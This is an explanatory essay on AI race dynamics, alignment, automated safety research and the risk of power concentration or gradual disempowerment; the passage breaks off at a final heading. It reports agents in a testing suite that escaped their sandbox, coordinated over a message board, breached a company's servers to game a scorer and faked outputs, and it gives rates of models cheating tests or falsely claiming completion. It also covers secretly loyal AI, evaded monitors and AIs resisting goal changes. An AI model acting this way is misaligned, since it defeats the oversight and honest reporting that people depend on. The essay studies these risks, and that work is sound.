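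OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after that late-September report, so the decision delayed the company by only weeks.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model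 training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this waiting period as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Six weeks is a substantial delay given Amodei's estimates of developers' leads. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of a six-month lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

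Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when the training begins. The company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. It had already disclosed the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

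The prospectus makes the delay easier to believe, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble. It also warns that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress compared with competitors. Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

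Taken literally, the race model implies less restraint than this between such close rivals. Developers may be more cautious than the model implies because an unsafe AI can hurt them long before any worldwide disaster, through lost customers, investigations and stolen models. They can also see and respond to one another's announcements, which the teams in the model can't. Still, the longest of these delays lasted a few months, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

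### Should a careful developer try to win?

Amodei accepts that companies should slow down but rejects stopping. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the argument. If things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and a 60% chance if anyone else does, then Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

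That depends on how likely Anthropic is to win and on how its presence affects the other developers. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 65% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it, a benefit of only 5 percentage points. If adding a strong competitor makes every developer hurry, and this lowers each one's chance of a good outcome by more than 5 points, Anthropic does harm by taking part. In the race model with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a fifth team lowers the chance of success from 25% to 20%. The drop matches the 5-point benefit only by coincidence, but a drop of that size would cancel it.

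Amodei answers that Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the model's terms, some precautions would slow a team down less because they would also raise its capability by attracting talented staff. This is plausible for precautions that job candidates can see and admire, but less so for an expensive delay to a training run, which gives a rival time to catch up.

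Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He thinks the "top" is still far too low to justify that tradeoff, and that a company in second place can set an example too. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant developer. If so, Amodei objects only to stopping alone; if not, the risk from authoritarian states isn't his deciding reason.

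Delay also leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, so it is only worthwhile if it makes AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Around 60 million people die every year, and AI might have saved some of them if it had arrived a year earlier. But about 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. A year's delay that achieved this would be worth it even if AI could have prevented every death that year, and even if we ignore future generations.

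Much therefore depends on what developers would do with extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long on their own. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models show the relevant faults, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for saving a lead until it is most useful. But the most useful time to slow down is also when the prize is closest and a rival's progress is most frightening, as it is for the committee in *AI 2027*.

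### Is winning worth more than a truce?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes accidents more likely, gives societies less time to adapt, and makes a country's rival more likely to race too, all for a prize that may be smaller than people think. The paper therefore rejects the usual case for racing, which it sets out as a prisoner's dilemma. On that view, a country should race whatever its rival does, because racing wins a great advantage over a rival that holds back and avoids defeat by one that races.

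The last point is the most damaging to the case for racing, because that case treats the rival's decision as fixed. Suppose a rival would race 40% of the time if we held back and 90% of the time if we raced. We would then be choosing between a probable truce and a probable race, so showing that racing is better whatever the rival does would not settle what to do.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also imply that racing would increase the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a country that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. An AI that could defeat a major power could also overwhelm its own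 makers if they lost control of it. A government that commanded such an AI would have little need for voters or courts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) illustrates the risk of war with a crisis over Taiwan that turns into one.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, which would make cooperation possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Whether that is right depends on what leaders believe about the danger and the value of winning. In the two-developer game above, mutual safety becomes stable only when the risk from being unsafe is above 51.5%. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at about 15 to 25%, and at that level of risk the game is still a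 prisoner's dilemma. But a 15% risk is high enough to make a truce the better choice for someone who thinks winning alone is barely better than sharing the benefits.

So governments could make a truce more likely by making defeat less terrible, even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed. In the race model, that means lowering *e*. A country has less reason to gamble if it expects a share of the medicine and wealth and doesn't expect its rival to use AI to conquer it. But a rival's promises to share the gains and not to attack are hard to believe if it would soon be strong enough to break them.

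All of this assumes that China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who questions that assumption in a chapter called "The most dangerous fiction: the rhetoric and reality of the AI race". China has capable AI companies, but competing to sell good models is different from a national effort to reach superintelligence first. If American leaders mistake one for the other, they may take risks to win a race China hasn't joined, and China may then join because it sees them racing.

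The size of the American lead doesn't show whether China is trying to catch up, since a country can be 6 to 12 months behind because it is trying and failing or because it has other aims. In either case, speed may be a poor way to stay ahead. If China can steal an American training recipe, as Lifland and colleagues think it probably could, every American advance also moves China forward. Time spent protecting the models, which Anthropic gives as one reason for its six-week delay, could preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

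## Will AI systems pursue what people intend?

A developer could take every precaution, want only good things for humanity, and still win the race with an AI that pursues something other than what the developer intended. The race model rules this out by assuming that an AI built with every precaution will work as intended.

While machines are weak, people can fix a wrong goal after it causes an accident. Tegmark's *Friendly AI* (2017), an extract from *Life 3.0*, explains why this would not hold for a superintelligence. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, a superintelligence is better at achieving its goals than we are at achieving ours. When those goals conflict, the superintelligence wins, as a chess engine does against a person. People with identical intentions could have built either the benevolent dictator or the conquerors.

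### Learning, adopting and keeping a goal

Tegmark splits the problem into three tasks: making an AI learn our goals, adopt them and retain them.

An AI can fail to learn what people want by taking them too literally. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible might arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. An AI could instead infer goals from what people do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. From a single observation of a firefighter carrying a baby out of a burning building, it could conclude that she values his life above her own comfort, or that she was cold and wanted to warm up. Many observations would rule out the second explanation. Learning people's goals is probably the task on which developers have made the most progress since 2017, because language models learn from so much human writing that developers don't have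 to specify obvious preferences, such as not wanting to be made sick.

An AI can also understand what we want without adopting it as a goal, just as a voter can understand a politician's goals without sharing them. Tegmark expected there to be little time for giving an AI our goals, because a very simple AI can't grasp them and one much cleverer than us may not let us change the goals it has. Children take years to pass from one stage to the other, but a rapidly self-improving AI might take days or hours. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by designing "corrigible" AI, which doesn't resist when people switch it off or change its goals.

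The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a clever AI would keep its goals without any help. An AI is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal, so it would protect the goal as it improved itself, just as most people would refuse a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their families. By the same reasoning, an AI would also defend itself and gather resources, even if its goal were slightly wrong. Tegmark imagines a robot whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. It avoids bombs because it can't save sheep after it has been blown up, and it looks for a gun because it can save more sheep with one.

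Tegmark doubts that goals are as stable as Omohundro thought. Suppose an AI's goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven, and it discovers that there are no souls. Its instructions don't cover this, and nobody can predict what it would do. Goals like "make human life meaningful" might turn out to have the same flaw.

Corrigibility also conflicts with goal retention, because an AI must let people change its goals if it is to be corrected, but it won't keep those goals if anyone can change them. A safe AI would have to accept changes from the right people and no one else.

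### The argument that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, think developers will fail at these tasks. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI. The book's central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, covers only superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques and understanding.

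People who doubt that AI systems will pursue what people intend first argue that developers grow these systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell what goal a system has by reading the finished numbers. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that language models only predict text, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are conventional software, which engineers understand. This describes the leading agents of 2026 poorly, because developers now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and the models do much of the planning themselves.

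Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't make it want to behave well. Evolution favoured ancestors who had many children, but it produced people who enjoy sex and invented contraception. Training that rewards helpfulness might similarly produce an AI with some other aim that led to helpful behaviour only during training. The warning is fair, but nobody supervised evolution, whereas developers can test a model, find a fault and retrain it.

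The third step is that an AI with strange aims would leave no room for people, as in Bostrom's paper-clip example, because keeping people happy and free is rarely the most efficient way to achieve other aims. This holds only if the AI gives human lives almost no weight. With billions of galaxies in reach, a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing one planet, so even a faint regard for people might keep them alive. It might not keep them free, as in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, where an AI keeps people alive in captivity.

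The fourth step is that people would lose the fight. That seems likely if humanity faces a single superintelligence, but less likely if many AIs have similar abilities and most of them still work for people.

The last step of the argument is that humanity gets only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a safety method that worked on weaker AIs would have to work the first time it was used on an AI that could kill everyone. The weaker AIs never had that power, so their good behaviour is limited evidence of how an AI that has it would behave.

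Much of the disagreement among experts is about this last step. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared those of two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both men think human extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects a countermeasure to follow each new danger. If an AI tries to manipulate you, he says, your own AI assistant will block it like a spam filter. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug.

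No technology meets Yampolskiy's standard, and most don't need to, because most bugs aren't fatal. LeCun's answer is weak for a different reason, which is that it depends on the assistant pursuing what its user intends, and that is the point in dispute.

Lawfare's review calls the book's thesis unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that the book proves less than it claims. Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). That is far from the certainty in the book's title, but it would still be an appalling risk.

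### Do present systems follow instructions?

AI systems mostly do what people intend in everyday use, and businesses wouldn't pay billions of dollars for agents that routinely ignored them. Failures are more common when a task is very hard or impossible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Few real tasks are impossible, so these rates don't describe everyday use. But a company that wants AI to do research will keep giving it tasks that nobody knows how to do.

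The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with tasks like these. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found flaws in a shared software store, used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's servers.

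Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and had about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had found a way to produce every answer within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

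Tegmark's three tasks help explain what went wrong. The agents had learned what people wanted, since many of them recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but still counted it as a way to reach a solution. They had failed to adopt the goal that the rules were meant to protect. Not all of them kept to the limits they recognised, either. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to change its instructions, posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

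Some of the evidence is more reassuring. A number of agents read the message board and refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs, all of them small and easy to notice. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. However, a hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, and a single agent started the message board.

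Tests of single agents may also miss this kind of failure. Researchers at Anthropic compared teams of AI agents with individual ones and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned.

### Do failures appear early enough to correct?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early signs of the attack and failed to act on others. The first message between agents dates from 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month, but the managers who handled an outage in early July didn't understand what these signs meant. Repairs to the software store happened to wipe the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had built another board. On 20 July, ten weeks after the first message and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in,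 OpenAI connected its agents to it.

OpenAI calculates that its monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running them on these tests. LeCun's side can therefore argue that the failure was visible and fixable, and that it did limited damage. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and no one at OpenAI acted on this one for weeks, even though the company had every reason to.

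It is also unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. The company found that increasingly elaborate cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This could remove the tendency to cheat or teach models to cheat where the graders won't notice. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine which, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and the planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour and whether developers' remedies address the cause. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that the problem persisted after the first fixes, though this time the company caught it before release.

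Developers also rate how dangerous their models could be. OpenAI says its Astra-class models may have "cyber-critical" capabilities, and it now requires monitoring whenever they use tools. Such ratings describe the harm a model could do, rather than the tendencies that a cheating rate measures. A weak model with bad tendencies can do little harm, but as models become more capable, safety depends more on their tendencies. These are harder to measure than capabilities because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

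### Can AI do the alignment research?

If alignment needs more work than people can do in time, AI might do some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the research literature, propose training methods, try them on a small AI model and share their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities was rejected.

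The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model gives honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five tests for each fault, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. Using several tests matters because methods that the agents tuned on a single test did not generalise well.

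The agents found improvements for all ten faults. Anthropic, where the work took place, reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from experienced human researchers. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because the 85% comes from the best of more than 150 attempts in each run, while the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. The humans also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. Price is a better argument for the agents, which cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher.

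Another experiment is closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so the figure may overstate how well its method works. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

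The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. Monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research that nobody can mark

All ten faults already had tests, but Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried about work that has no clear standard of success and that people are bad at judging. The most important example is deciding whether a new AI is safe enough to use. Researchers can't find out by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they must rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what these imply.

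Combining the evidence incorrectly could be disastrous even if every experiment is sound. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous AI. The chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all share the same blind spot. Copies of one AI have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so ten studies run by those copies may provide much less evidence than ten independent studies.

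The research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing the research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researcher was looking for. If people wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may not get to correct the mistake with further experiments, as physicists eventually did when they discarded the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves.

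Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train AIs on research that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to research they can't, or they could break hard questions into parts small enough to check. Neither method is ready. Human researchers share some of the same weaknesses, so refusing AI help wouldn't remove the problem. It would be safer to use AIs to research faults that people can already measure, and to keep people responsible for deciding whether to deploy.

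### From today's agents to superintelligence

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle what a much more capable system would do. Today's monitors work partly because models reason in text that people can read, and future models might not. Successors to the agents that clumsily faked some of their outputs in July could do it well. A superintelligence might also behave perfectly in every test because it could tell it was being tested, and its record would then look the same as that of an AI that shared our goals.

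The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that training can produce agents that understand a rule and break it anyway. It does not confirm Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim that everyone would die, which requires an AI with stable aims that it would pursue against all of humanity. No one has observed such an AI. The agents in the attack were trying to get a passing score, got in one another's way and misunderstood how the scorer worked. Nothing in the published findings suggests that they had a lasting plan of their own.

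Even perfect alignment would not settle whose intentions an AI follows. If OpenAI had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, perfectly aligned agents would have carried it out.

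## Who holds power once AI can do most work?

AI could lead to a bad outcome even if it obeys people. A small group could use it to seize power, or most people could slowly lose their influence as AI takes over the work others relied on them to do.

### Why coups need accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the first route. It starts from the fact that a ruler needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but 190 legislators still voted against the decree within hours. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out.

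AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The most overt method is for a leader to replace them with AI systems that obey only him, an arrangement Davidson and colleagues call "singular loyalty". Each replacement could be legal and save money, so there might be no obvious moment to object.

A developer could also hide the loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later take orders from the head of the company that built them. If AI systems do most AI research, a system with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into its successors, and people would have few chances to notice. Staff at Anthropic already read only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that its automated monitors flag, and a monitor could have the same secret loyalty as the system it checks.

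The third risk factor is that a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to gain power step by step and wouldn't need an army at the start. Developers use new models before releasing them, and this head start would be a much bigger advantage if AI progress sped up.

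Davidson and colleagues want developers to write and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest models with several groups that can check one another. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The last measure lowers the chance that most of the army is compromised, but raises the chance that some of it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given supplier has secretly made its robots loyal to a particular person. If one supplier equips the whole army, there is a 5% chance that the whole army is compromised. If three suppliers equip a third each, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7%, and their robots would also need to be loyal to the same person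 to act together. But the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 14%, and a third of an army can do a lot of damage.

Rules against misuse are harder to apply in a constitutional crisis, because both sides usually claim that the law supports them. An AI that obeys whoever holds office would obey a president who had just cancelled an election, while an AI that judges the law for itself might disobey a legitimate government by mistake. The safest time to decide which rule an AI should follow is before a crisis, when nobody knows which side the rule will help.

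### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a second route, in which people lose power without anyone seizing it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without human work. In the United States, pay for labour comes to about 60% of economic output and consumer spending to about 70%. AI that replaced workers would end the dependence on human work. It would also weaken deliberate control, because people without wages have less to spend and can't threaten to strike.

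Competition would drive the change even if everyone wanted people to stay in charge. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose customers to a faster rival. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that letting a human surgeon operate might one day seem as irresponsible as letting a child operate while visiting a parent at work.

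Many economists would reply that there is always more work to do. Comparative advantage means that people could still find jobs even if AI were better at everything, because AI would be most valuable where its lead was largest and people could do the rest. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks that dealing with people could cost more than their work was worth. He points out that companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. A person in a fully automated office might similarly slow everything down and make errors that AIs had to correct.

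Wages could rise for years before they fall. While AI can do only some tasks, it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, much as a faster kitchen makes a good waiter more valuable. Once few such tasks remain, too many people compete for them, which pushes wages down. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

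Once AI can do most work, people could still live well on investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, an outcome called "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", they would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food could become expensive even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

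### When a state stops living on wages

An example with invented numbers illustrates the change in government. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and AI then triples the country's output but halves its total wages. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits, mostly of AI firms in the second column | 400 | 2,700 |
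| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 540 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 630 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

After AI, the government has more than twice as much revenue, but it depends less on workers and more on AI firms. Before AI, a wave of strikes or emigration that cut wages by a fifth would have cost it 14% of its revenue, even without counting the damage to profits. Afterwards, the same cut in wages would cost it 3%. If AI firms moved a fifth of their profits abroad, it would lose 17%, so a finance minister would give their concerns priority over workers'.

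Now suppose the government pays 400 billion of its revenue to households. With their after-tax wages, they then have 610 billion, up from 420 billion before AI. Ordinary people are 45% richer, but the government could take away about two-thirds of their income by reversing its decision. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because using the state to fix an economic problem makes people more dependent on the state just as it needs them less. Duvenaud also expects politics to become less stable, because people who live on government payments can get ahead only by campaigning for larger ones.

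States funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, already work somewhat like this. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their governments give citizens a good deal of money but very little say in how they are governed.

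Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Norway is only one country, though, and it still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse, police the streets and run the ministries, whereas a state with advanced AI might not need its citizens for this work.

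*Position* argues that governments should pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Early action makes sense, but the tax would also shift public revenue towards AI, the source its supporters worry about. Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, so they face the same tension.

### How one loss causes another

A state needs its people for more than tax. Citizens can also revolt as a last resort, but a government with AI surveillance and automated police might be able to stop a protest before it formed. Laws could also become so complicated that politicians relied on AI to write them and citizens relied on AI to understand them. Elections would continue, but elected politicians might make fewer and fewer of the decisions.

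Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but until now they have needed living people to carry them, so an idea that ruined its followers eventually declined. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. AI systems that wrote for one another could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people.

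A pattern of behavior has already passed from one AI to others through public writing. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This small case is weaker evidence that culture could function without people, because Sydney spread through people who found it fascinating and passed it on.

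The losses could reinforce one another. AI firms that earned most of the money could pay for lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Voters persuaded by this might support looser rules, which would let the firms earn more. The same links can also protect people, since voters sometimes force governments to restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues show that both effects are possible, but they don't measure which is stronger.

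That gap is central to Jedlička's criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He complains that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, fear that a bank will collapse can cause it to collapse. A serious conflict over AI could therefore begin long before AI does most of the work.

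Resistance would be most effective while employers and armies still needed people. But it could backfire. A government frightened by riots would have a strong reason to automate its police, and a country that limited AI might fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

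### Would votes and property still protect people?

If people own all the AIs and every AI does what its owner wants, it may seem that people must still be in control. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends relying on property rights, freedom of contract and democracy with a comparison to Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, including falling wages and concentrated power, and concluded that society needed radical change. Wages are now far higher than in his time and political power is more widely shared, and the paper credits liberal institutions for both.

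The history fits the opposing argument equally well. Factories needed workers, armies needed recruits, and offices needed people who could read, so governments had practical reasons to educate their citizens and give them rights. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Marx's mistake is reassuring about AI only if the institutions would have turned out as well without that need. We can't tell from the industrial age whether they would have, because the institutions and the need for people were both present.

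Owning property also doesn't guarantee lasting power. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and the best political connections, and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People with shares in today's companies could similarly miss out on the companies that matter later. Having AI advisers invest for them would help, but only if they had savings and the law let them buy the right shares.

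Legal ownership also needs someone to enforce it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers a proposal to give AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that they would gain from respecting the same rights in people. It argues that these rights protect people only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement. If AI remains a tool, the same reasoning applies to the people who control it, because workers can't bargain by withholding labour that those people no longer need.

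*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical. It guesses that this kind of loss is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who counts every delegated decision as a loss. People give up little control when they let a pilot fly the plane, since they still choose the destination and can take another airline. Delegating to AI disempowers people when they can no longer choose its goals or replace it.

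The ten-to-one estimate is only a guess, and the two dangers it separates could arrive together. Duvenaud thinks a gradual loss followed by a sudden one is most likely. Once machines do much of the military's work and citizens have few connections to the state, a coup would meet less resistance.

### Could AI advisers protect people?

Aligned AI could warn people that they are losing influence and help them do something about it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI systems could represent people in lawmaking that affects them when they can't follow it themselves. A nurse with no time to read a 900-page health bill could have an AI read it and argue for her views. Laws might then reflect what people want more closely than they do when people only vote every few years. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on similar AI delegates, and Duvenaud calls well-aligned advisers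 the biggest reason for hope.

Duvenaud says loyal AI advisers might not be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with some wars. His everyday example is clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and creators know it's bad, but a creator who stops making it loses the audience to others. Giving every creator a loyal AI wouldn't change that. Better advisers could, however, make it easier to negotiate and enforce an agreement to stop, and Duvenaud says it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

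His other reason is that governments may not let citizens have such advisers. Almost everyone wants AI to refuse to help build a bomb, but a government might also forbid it to help organise a very effective protest, while the government's own AI did whatever officials asked. Safeguards against coups have a similar problem, because a rule that stops AI from helping to overthrow a government could protect a bad government as well as a good one.

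### Abundance or tyranny from the same machines

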